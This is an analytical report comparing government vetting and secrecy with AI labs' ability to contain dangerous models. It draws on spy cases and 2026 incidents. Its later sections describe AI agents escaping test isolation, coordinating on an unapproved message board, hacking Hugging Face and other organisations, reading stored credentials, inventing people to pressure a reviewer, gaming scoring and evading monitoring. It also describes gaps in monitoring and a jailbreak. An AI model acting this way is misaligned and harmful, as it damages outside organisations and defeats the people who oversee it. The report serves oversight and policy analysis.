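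Security teams have the least influence over executives, who know the most. Aernout Reijmer, ASML's head of security until September 2025, guessed that 90% of companies ignore the possibility that a spy might compromise one of their executives. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of two extramarital affairs, one of them with an alleged Chinese spy. The reports remain allegations. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security chiefs, told Reuters that "security teams don't have a veto" over an executive's private life. They can, however, have a veto over the use of company systems. A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights binds the chief executive as much as a new engineer, provided that nobody in the company can order an exception.

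## How governments vet staff and how well they keep secrets

The US government can ask applicants questions that a private employer can't, compare their answers with police and intelligence records, and deny them classified work if any doubt remains. It can also send people it clears to prison for revealing the secrets they learn. People who want states to guard frontier AI usually have this system in mind.

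### How an American clearance works

To get a security clearance, a person needs a federal agency, or a company that already does classified work, to sponsor them for a job that requires access to classified information. With rare exceptions, that person must be a US citizen, so the ordinary system would exclude many of the labs' researchers, including permanent residents. The level of clearance depends on how much harm a leak could do. Leaking Confidential information could cause damage to national security, Secret information serious damage, and Top Secret information "exceptionally grave" damage.

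The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes, jobs, foreign travel and contacts, relatives, debts, arrests and drug use. Lying on it is a crime. The government is slowly replacing it with a simpler form. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials in charge of reforming the vetting system.

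Investigators then check the answers. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Investigators search criminal, credit and other records, and for Top Secret clearances they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

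An official called an adjudicator weighs the results against 13 published guidelines, covering areas such as foreign influence, money, alcohol and the handling of protected information. Unfavourable information about an applicant doesn't automatically lead to refusal, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, on the blog of a job board for cleared workers. The adjudicator considers nine factors, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago it happened and whether someone could use it for blackmail. If doubt remains, the rules favour national security over the applicant. Applicants who face refusal receive a statement of reasons and can contest it.

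The CIA, the NSA and some other agencies also use polygraph (lie-detector) tests. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening staff, because many honest people fail the test for each spy it catches. Agencies still use them, partly because nervous applicants confess things during the interview.

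A clearance makes someone eligible to see secrets, but they also need a work-related reason to see any particular one. Agencies compartmentalise the most sensitive intelligence, and staff read it in shielded, soundproofed rooms where phones are forbidden. RAND drew on most of these measures for its higher security levels for algorithmic insights.

Under the Espionage Act, giving defence secrets to a person not entitled to them carries up to ten years in prison for each offence, and passing them to a foreign government can carry a life sentence or the death penalty. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who posted secret documents in an online chat group, received 15 years, while Linwei Ding received less than one year for stealing Google's AI secrets. Prosecutors did not have to prove that Teixeira meant to help a foreign state, which the judge found they had failed to do in the espionage case against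 Ding. If the government classified a lab's secrets, it could threaten thieves with much longer sentences.

### What happens after someone is cleared

Investigators used to repeat their checks about every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency stopped offering these reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly search criminal, financial and other records for new information about people with clearances and alert security staff when they find something.

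The main benefit of continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. DCSA estimates that it does so three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones, according to a previous report by the Performance Accountability Council. For every 100 people enrolled, it produces about 1.13 new alerts each quarter that require action. A lab that enrolled 5,000 employees could expect about 57 a quarter, most of them probably about debts, arrests or other problems unrelated to spying.

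The government has had trouble keeping up with alerts from continuous vetting. The alerts officials had to review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025, according to GAO's testimony to Congress (Czyz 2026, *Personnel Vetting*). Contractors have complained about how officials handle the alerts and asked for figures on continuous vetting (Jamison 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). In the spring of 2026 the council rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

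Vetting alerts help only if someone acts on them. In September 2026, an inspector general reported that dozens of federal immigration employees had stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns (Newhouse, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security disputed this and denied that the employees had held national security positions for years without proper vetting.

### What a company needs before it can do classified work

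A company also needs clearance. Like an individual, it must be sponsored by an agency or by a cleared contractor that has classified work for it. DCSA then examines who owns and controls the company. If foreign investors or directors have too much influence, the company has to limit it, for example by putting cleared American citizens on its board to oversee the classified work. Its most senior manager and its security officer need personal clearances, and it must run a programme to detect insider threats. It needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises.

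A frontier lab might find the foreign ownership rules as hard to meet as the staff rules, since the labs raise money around the world. A lab could clear only one team for government work and leave most of its researchers without clearances, but its ordinary research would then be outside the clearance system.

Outside inspection is the biggest difference from a lab's own security programme. *GAO Identifies Shortfalls in DCSA Industrial Data Security Oversight* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducted more than 4,600 security reviews at contractors' sites in the 2025 fiscal year and documented 815 violations, or about 18 for every 100 reviews. The agency also had 1,032 weaknesses recorded as unresolved.

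Nearly 60% of the violations were "data spills", in which classified information ended up on an unclassified system. Lab employees do something similar when they discuss an unpublished training method on Slack. A contractor that spills data has broken a federal rule and may have to answer to an inspector, while a lab has broken at most its own policy.

Britain has similar levels of vetting. Most government staff pass a baseline check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. People with access to potential terrorist targets need a Counter-Terrorist Check. Regular access to Secret material requires Security Check clearance, which adds a review of credit and Security Service records. Developed Vetting, for regular access to Top Secret material, adds a long personal interview, a detailed review of finances and interviews with referees. Non-citizens can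 sometimes get these clearances if they have lived in Britain long enough, though individual posts may require citizenship. Lab vetting modelled on the British system might therefore exclude fewer foreign researchers than vetting modelled on the American one.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities*. They listed vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among the field's priorities, but not in the top ten. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, but this gives them no obvious reason to favour or oppose vetting.

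### How many people, how long and how many refusals

Czyz told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the government relies on more than four million people with clearances, according to EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) says the agency continuously vets about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors. Jones cites a GAO figure of 5.4 million people in the national security workforce in October 2022, about 5 million of them in or working for the Defense Department. The totals cover different groups at different dates.

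Clearances take months. The government has long measured only the fastest 90% of cases, so these averages leave out the slowest tenth:

| Period | Group | Top Secret or similar | Secret or similar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | Whole government | 206 days | 122 days | Performance Accountability Council |
| October to December 2025 | Whole government | 205 days | 92 days | Performance Accountability Council |
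| October to December 2025 | Contractors | 227 days | 156 days | ClearanceJobs |
| January to March 2026 | Whole government | 148 days | 85 days | Performance Accountability Council |

The contractor figures come from ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). They matter most for labs, whose staff would probably go through the system as contractors. The government has become faster, but its new targets are 75 days for high-risk positions and 40 for moderate-risk ones. In 2026 officials began to count every case, and ClearanceJobs later reported that a Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average by that measure. The investigation takes 97 of those days, and adjudication, which only involves reading the results and deciding, takes 126.

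Anthropic grew by about 4,400 people in the 21 months to September 2026, or roughly 200 a month. If each had waited 227 days for a clearance, about 1,500 recruits would have been waiting at any time. Government agencies have the same problem on a smaller scale. CISA, the cyber-defence agency, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, according to its chief, while it was trying to rebuild after staff cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026).

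Most agencies therefore let people start work after a quick preliminary check, while the full investigation continues. About 80% of the workers in the system begin this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. AI labs would recognise the risk of letting people start before vetting is complete. Jones describes 486 contractors whom the government refused clearance in 2017. It had already given 165 of them temporary clearances, and 151 of those had problems that only the full investigation uncovered.

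Published figures suggest that US security clearances are rarely refused. In fiscal year 2021, the Defense Department's adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and denied or revoked 1,810 (0.22%), but the total includes cases that had nothing to do with clearances. The last published rates for named intelligence agencies, from 2015, ranged from 0% at the Defense Intelligence Agency to 8.5% at the CIA. The FBI reported 0.1%, partly because it dropped unsuitable applicants before the clearance stage and didn't count them as refusals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, blacked out the refusal figures in its last published report, for 2019.

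People with something to hide may never apply, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that the checks are useless. It doesn't show that they catch spies either. Money was a reason for 378 of the 486 refusals in 2017 and foreign influence for 33, and some refusals had several reasons.

All these statistics deserve caution, because GAO checked 305 of them for the spring of 2024 and found 63% inaccurate or incomplete. One agency reported deciding 839 Top Secret cases for contractors when its own records showed 142. Most of the timing errors came from a calculation that made the process look faster than it was. The council's two reports for the spring of 2026 give DCSA's backlog as 121,000 cases and as more than 152,000, without explaining the difference. *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in July 2026 GAO urged ODNI to act on GAO's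 priority recommendations, which GAO said could strengthen oversight of clearances.

### Five people who passed

The system's best-known failures are people it trusted.

| Person | Position | Undetected for | What exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British physicist on the Manhattan Project | About 8 years, 1941 to 1949 | Americans decoded Soviet telegrams |
| Aldrich Ames | CIA officer | Nearly 9 years, 1985 to 1994 | A hunt for a mole, helped by his bank records |
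| Robert Hanssen | FBI agent | Over 21 years with breaks, 1979 to 2001 | A file that the FBI bought from a Russian source |
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor | Roughly a year, 2012 to 2013 | He identified himself to the press |
| Jack Teixeira | Air National Guard computer technician | About a year, 2022 to 2023 | The documents spread online |

A routine clearance review exposed none of them.

Fuchs was a German communist who fled to Britain in 1933. Britain's security service, MI5, had a report from the German authorities about his politics but distrusted its Nazi source. Britain badly needed physicists and accepted the risk. The Americans relied on Britain's assurances and didn't investigate him. At Los Alamos, where scientists had won more freedom to discuss each other's work than the army wanted, he learned much more than his own task required. After his conviction in 1950, Britain began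 investigating people for its most sensitive posts instead of only checking its files for damaging information.

Ames sold the Soviet Union the names of the CIA's agents there, and at least ten of them died. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house while earning less than $70,000 a year. A colleague reported his spending in 1989, but the CIA accepted his story that his wife's family was rich. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991. After his case, Congress and President Bill Clinton gave investigators more access to the finances of people with clearances. Today's continuous vetting might well have flagged his money.

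It probably would not have caught Hanssen, who avoided conspicuous spending. The FBI never gave him a polygraph in 25 years, even though he worked on Soviet espionage. It spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer instead. Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had voiced suspicions in 1990. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general blamed weak internal security at the FBI more than Hanssen's cleverness. The bureau has since given polygraphs to many more of its staff.

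Snowden's motive was political. He thought the NSA's mass surveillance was wrong, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the telephone programme he exposed was unlawful. Debts, arrests and foreign friends are poor predictors of that kind of decision. A private company, USIS, had carried out his reinvestigation two years before the leak. The government later accused USIS of submitting hundreds of thousands of incomplete background checks and stopped using it. After the leak, the NSA began requiring two people for some tasks that system administrators like Snowden had done alone.

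Teixeira got a Top Secret clearance although his school had suspended him over remarks about weapons and the police had at first refused him a gun permit. His supervisors later saw him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job and warned him more than once, but they didn't report it properly. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and the Pentagon ordered tighter control of Top Secret documents and better detection of electronic devices in secure rooms.

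In three of the five cases, someone close to the culprit had noticed something, and the organisation failed to follow it up. OpenAI's managers allegedly did the same with warnings about its systems. A lab could follow up warnings better without any clearance system. It could also copy the NSA's two-person rule, as Anthropic has done for its model weights.

Only Fuchs was already working for a foreign power, or about to start, when he joined secret work. The others changed after joining, or acted on views that a background check wouldn't treat as a danger. A government's legal powers therefore help most when it keeps using them after hiring. The older American system seldom did this, and left long gaps between checks.

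### China's tighter control of travel

Ames met his Soviet handlers in Vienna, Bogotá and Caracas. American clearance holders have to report foreign travel, and some need approval, but most can still take holidays abroad. China has gone further in restricting travel, often for people who don't work for the state.

In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials worried that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain one of them to gain leverage over China. The following month The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek had handed over their passports, so they could not travel freely.

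China's travel limits give foreign intelligence services fewer chances to approach a researcher in person, but they don't prevent online contact or the recruitment of spies inside China. They also hurt China, because researchers learn from foreign colleagues and some may leave for good before the rules apply to them. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods and its models' weights, so a travel ban protects only what it doesn't publish. No public evidence shows how many leaks these rules have prevented. American labs could not copy them, though RAND's researchers suggest strict travel rules for staff with access to the most sensitive insights.

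### When attackers got into government systems

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most background investigations, discovered that hackers had stolen files on more than 22 million people. American officials blamed China. The hackers had used a contractor's login and had access to the agency's systems for about a year. The stolen files included answers to Standard Form 86, which covered the debts, relatives and foreign contacts of people with access to secrets. The agency's inspector general had warned for years that its security was poor.

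Vetting a lab's staff would create similar files about its researchers. A foreign intelligence service that stole them would learn whom to approach and how. The government started building a safer computer system for vetting in 2016 and planned to finish it in 2019. Czyz told Congress that it now expects to finish in 2027. She said it had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones up to 2024, and would spend $2.2 billion more. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, said at the same hearing that poor oversight had "allowed DCSA to fail".

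The intelligence agencies have also lost some of their most dangerous tools. In August 2016, an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, a month before the group published the tool. In May, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. The public still doesn't know how the group got the tools.

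While investigating the Shadow Brokers leak, the FBI found that Harold Martin, a cleared contractor, had taken secret material home for about two decades. Agents seized about 50 terabytes of data from him, though not all of it was classified. For comparison, an AI model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte. Prosecutors never showed that Martin had supplied the Shadow Brokers.

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. A CIA task force found that the unit that built them had put making weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Its staff shared administrators' passwords, nobody effectively controlled removable drives, and security had become "woefully lax". An employee, Joshua Schulte, had copied the tools about a year earlier and was later sentenced to 40 years in prison. The task force admitted that if he had given them to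 a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks, the CIA might still not have known. This is the strongest official evidence that states aren't naturally good at keeping secrets. The CIA's hackers were competing with other countries rather than for customers, but they neglected security for much the same reason that the labs' employees describe.

The breaches by Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to China's Ministry of State Security, are harder to classify as company or government failures. By 2024 the group had entered the networks of at least nine American telephone and internet companies and reached systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The companies owned the networks, but federal law requires them to make wiretapping possible, which helped create the target. The group also spent about nine months inside the network of one state's Army National Guard.

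In December 2024 the Treasury Department disclosed that Chinese hackers had reached unclassified documents through a supplier's software. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint to enter systems at several agencies, including the one that looks after America's nuclear weapons, which reported only a small effect. A month later the federal courts reported attacks on their electronic filing system. As with the labs, the intruders came in through everyday office systems, and they aren't known to have taken Top Secret material in any of the three incidents.

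Senior officials can also bypass the protections, and security officers in government have little more power over their bosses than those in companies do. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss plans to strike Yemen in a group that included a journalist whom one of them had added by mistake. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Hegseth's messages could have endangered American forces.

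Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has said that Anthropic's Mythos broke into classified systems, though a senator's account is weaker evidence than a technical report. Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so how to interpret the break-in depends heavily on where the model started and who gave it access. If officials invited the attack to find weaknesses in their defences, it was ordinary security testing with an unusually strong tool. If nobody authorised it, Anthropic failed to control its model and the government failed to keep it out.

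Government protection also depends on political priorities. In 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop hostile states from acquiring advanced technology, and it coordinated the original charges against Ding. The government has since reportedly disbanded it. Prosecutors can still bring such cases, but labs can't count on the government to keep giving them the same attention.

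### Why counting incidents doesn't settle it

This list of failures is longer and more serious than the one for AI companies, but that doesn't mean governments are worse at keeping secrets.

The US government has vetted far more people than AI labs have, and for much longer. Katherine Herbig, a researcher at the Pentagon's centre for the study of personnel security, counted 209 Americans who committed espionage or related crimes between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. If four million people held clearances throughout, that is one known case a year for every 1.3 million of them. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 employees would expect one known case in more than 250 years. Finding no spy in a lab's first five years would therefore be almost no evidence of good security, while finding one would make its rate of known cases about 50 times the government's.

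This rate is too crude to support a firm conclusion. Some of the 209 never held a clearance, the number of cleared people has changed greatly, and the count leaves out spies who haven't been caught. It would have missed Hanssen for more than 21 years. A foreign intelligence service interested in AI would also concentrate on a few thousand lab employees, while most of the four million people with clearances know little that it wants.

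No published study appears to compare how often companies and governments lose secrets of similar value. The closest figure is DCSA's 18 violations per 100 reviews, but it counts rule violations by contractors rather than lost secrets, and nobody inspects the labs under the same rules. The figure also rises when inspectors look harder.

Agencies and labs have also faced different attackers. Hostile intelligence services have targeted the NSA and the CIA since they were founded, while the known intruders at OpenAI and Anthropic were mostly individuals, contractors and tiny security firms. A lab that loses its employees' messages to three researchers using $3,000 worth of AI has failed to stop a weaker attacker than an agency that lost data to a Chinese state group. But Schulte, Snowden and Teixeira were insiders with no known help from a foreign service, and they leaked secrets from agencies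 that have all the legal powers the labs lack.

Governments and AI companies also disclose their failures differently. Auditors, inspectors general, courts and congressional committees publish what they find about agencies, often against the agencies' wishes. But agencies can classify a breach, and the public learned of the CIA task force's findings only when a senator released them in 2020. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year, and nobody had the power to make it disclose the breach sooner. Both records are therefore incomplete, and nobody can tell which one leaves out more.

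Successes are even harder to count. Thousands of people who worked on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park kept silent until the 1970s, though one of them, John Cairncross, passed secrets to the Soviet Union during the war. The US Air Force flew the F-117 stealth aircraft for seven years before admitting in 1988 that it existed. Lockheed, a private company, designed and built the plane with cleared staff. Companies also have successes of this kind, but outsiders can't count the algorithms that labs have kept to themselves, just as they can't count the agents nobody has exposed.

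The same specialists could make a more direct comparison by attacking a lab's systems and an agency's, with equal money and time for each, and reporting how far they got. Governments already run such tests on their own networks, and METR has attacked Anthropic's monitoring system, but nobody has published a test that compares a lab with an agency.

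## Whether companies or governments can contain a dangerous model

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the British government's testing institute, each discovered that AI agents they were testing had acted against real organisations on the internet. All three were measuring how well models can hack, so they had switched off or reduced the safeguards used for ordinary customers. The tests differed in size and design, but they offer as good a comparison as any from that year of how companies and a state body handle the same problem.

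The case for leaving dangerous AI with the labs assumes that the people who build a model know best how to restrain it. Even if they do, the labs must apply that knowledge in their routine work, and outsiders must be able to check the result.

### How OpenAI lost control of a test

OpenAI was testing a research model that it never meant to release. It had cut the agents off from the internet and, in many of the tests, from each other, but they found ways around both limits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unapproved message between agents to 12 May and the first unapproved internet access to 26 May.

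By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), written for the research group Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unapproved message board that week and about 700 joined the attack. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

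OpenAI had several chances to stop this. An internal team noticed unapproved messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. Security staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests without understanding that the agents had been cooperating. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off and four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

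OpenAI already had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used the software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later estimated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because the company had improved the software using what it learned from the incident. The staff on call had also received an alert in June and let the test continue.

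OpenAI also found that adding ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and controls could make its models more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same test. That may not be enough when there are many agents. If 700 of 1,200 agents would join an attack without those controls, about seven would still join after a hundredfold reduction, and a single agent set up the message board that the others used.

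The company now monitors the reasoning of all its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also isolates tests more strictly, and it expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that in six runs, grouped into three incidents, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests involved an environment run by Irregular, an outside firm. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open.

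The earliest incident dated from April, so about three months passed before anyone noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected a break-in. Without Anthropic's review, the public might never have heard of the incidents.

Anthropic had mostly checked a sample of test transcripts afterwards. According to rud.is, its monitoring covered only 0.2% of the type of traffic in which the incidents occurred. If a run contained 100 exchanges that would look suspicious to a reviewer, a random 0.2% sample would include at least one of them about 18% of the time.

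On 30 July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' behaviour. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models, which had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later explanation is more credible because it is less flattering, though Anthropic had not finished its analysis.

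According to Frenkel and colleagues, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge, so the failures did not come from one lab's habits alone.

Anthropic's longest failure concerned people's use of its models. For eleven months, its biological filters did not run on contractors' traffic. According to The Next Web, the company admitted that its February risk report had not considered the platforms carrying that traffic as a source of risk. Its specialists had built the filters and put them on its public products, but nobody had checked whether they were also running for contractors.

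In another case, an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody was monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started another agent, which deleted a large number of other jobs. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

### The government institute's own test

In July AISI, part of the British government's technology department, tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. It deliberately let the agents use the internet, as a human attacker could, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

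In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on human vigilance.

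Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs. Anthropic had drawn some hope from its own incidents, in which an older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. AISI's result is a reason to doubt that hope, because Mythos 5 was then the most capable model that Anthropic let anyone outside the company use.

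AISI had judged in earlier years that the risk of giving agents internet access was acceptable, and it did not revisit this quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

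Like the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic had made the mistake of giving persistent agents tasks that they could not complete as intended, without a safe way to give up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Two of Anthropic's three incidents began after Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target.

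| Case | Scale | Time before someone stopped it | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | About 700 agents joined the attack | About ten weeks from the first unapproved message | Hugging Face's disclosure, then OpenAI's monitoring |
| Anthropic's three organisations | 6 of 141,006 runs | About three months | Anthropic's review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic's missing biological filters | About 133 million exchanges | Eleven months | Anthropic's investigation, after an outside tip about another problem |
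| AISI's test | 10 of 122 runs | Three days | AISI's general security monitoring |

AISI was by far the fastest. It contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it and published its account a week later. But 122 runs are far easier to watch than 141,006, and AISI was partly lucky. It had nothing in place to monitor the agents as they worked, so it was alerted by software that looks for unusual traffic leaving its network. It is now adding such monitoring and tightening controls on internet access.

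### What only a developer can find out

The labs' advantage in understanding is clearest in the investigations that followed. OpenAI reviewed the training of the model behind the attack and found that agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for shortcuts. Some had been rewarded for tasks they completed this way, and OpenAI thinks this may have taught the model to behave as it did in July.

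Anthropic tested a similar idea. Models learn many skills through reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks in artificial environments and earn rewards for success. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before that training did nothing so extreme, and nor did several of Anthropic's public models. Another AI simulated the computers, so the results can't show exactly what the model would do on a real network, but they make it much more likely that flawed training environments are one cause.

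A government institute could not have done either study alone, because it would have needed the training records, the training environments and enough computing power to retrain a large model. This supports the premise that the labs understand their systems best.

But Anthropic knew much of this before the summer. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to cheat. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated checks, which left flawed environments in use. By then the company was producing new environments faster than it could vet them.

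### People, pay and computing power

In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million (about $160 million), according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Anthropic spends that much on its staff, including shares, in about nine days. Even without the shares, it spends over $100,000 per employee in three months. A government that wants to hire the same people has to persuade them to give up most of their income.

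A modest public budget can pay for a lot of testing if a company grants access to the model, but it can't pay for experiments that involve training frontier models. AISI paid about $85 for each long run with Claude in its earlier hacking tests. At that rate, its 122 runs in July would have cost about $10,000.

The government also relies on the labs for some of its resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for Britain's new AI biosecurity programme, compared with £165 million of public money, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain must not depend entirely on technology built overseas. Officials may find it harder to criticise a supplier when their laboratory relies on its free credits.

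Britain has also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's investigators will still need the labs' records to find out why an agent misbehaved.

The American equivalent, CAISI, had trouble choosing a leader. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that the Commerce Department had planned to appoint Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, but changed its mind while he was completing the paperwork. The job was expected to go to Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science. Fall has managed large-scale government research, but the department had passed over someone with firsthand knowledge of the labs' work.

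Access was uneven even within the US government. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview while CISA reportedly had no access to it.

### What outsiders could not check

AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows how much a capable government tester still depends on the company. Before the model's release in April 2026, AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards against many kinds of dangerous requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that outside testers it had brought in confirmed this. But AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

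A meaningful check of the fix would have taken some time. If experts take six hours on average to find a jailbreak, and the fix changed nothing, a second six-hour attempt would still fail about 37% of the time, wrongly suggesting that the fix had worked. After 24 hours, that chance falls below 2%. The six-hour average is a guess from a single case, and a real fix may close one route and leave others open. Still, the public was relying on the company's word about something that outside experts might have settled in a few days.

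OpenAI's safeguards may well have been sound, and the company also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. But it had no obligation to wait for AISI's verdict or act on it. Transformer pointed out that the same was true of Anthropic and every other lab.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to limit their investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the unapproved messages in May and June and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt said the agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. The two groups did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

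Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and they took no payment from the company. They could therefore establish why agents had joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test was scored in order to trick the scoring system. The investigators could not say whether OpenAI's repairs would prevent another attack.

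METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and it would require deep access to the company's systems.

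Governments have mostly asked for access rather than required it. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluations, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check developers' work, but until there is one, companies can decline the offer.

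### What expertise secured

The labs' defenders can point out that the companies found and disclosed much of this themselves. Anthropic told three organisations about break-ins that at least two of them had missed. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work months before the July incidents. After the incidents, it suspended outside hacking tests until the testers accepted stricter rules. Testers must now isolate the model, state what is off limits, confirm that each task is solvable, and watch the agents. An official inspector would have needed months to learn enough to write those rules.

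Outsiders also found things that the labs had missed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew of it. AISI found the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and a METR employee found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In late September, a month after OpenAI, METR and Redwood had reported on the Hugging Face attack, a separate group of engineers and researchers published new findings showing that OpenAI's agents had tried to send messages to Anthropic's Claude. Outsiders can be useful without knowing more than the developer, because they ask questions that the developer's staff have stopped asking and don't have to get a model ready by a certain date.

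In September, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. The company then reviewed its records and found other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed. It paused training of its most advanced models and later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, and that decision was the safeguard that worked. The earlier safeguards had failed even though OpenAI by then knew as much about this kind of failure as any organisation and had spent two months trying to prevent another.

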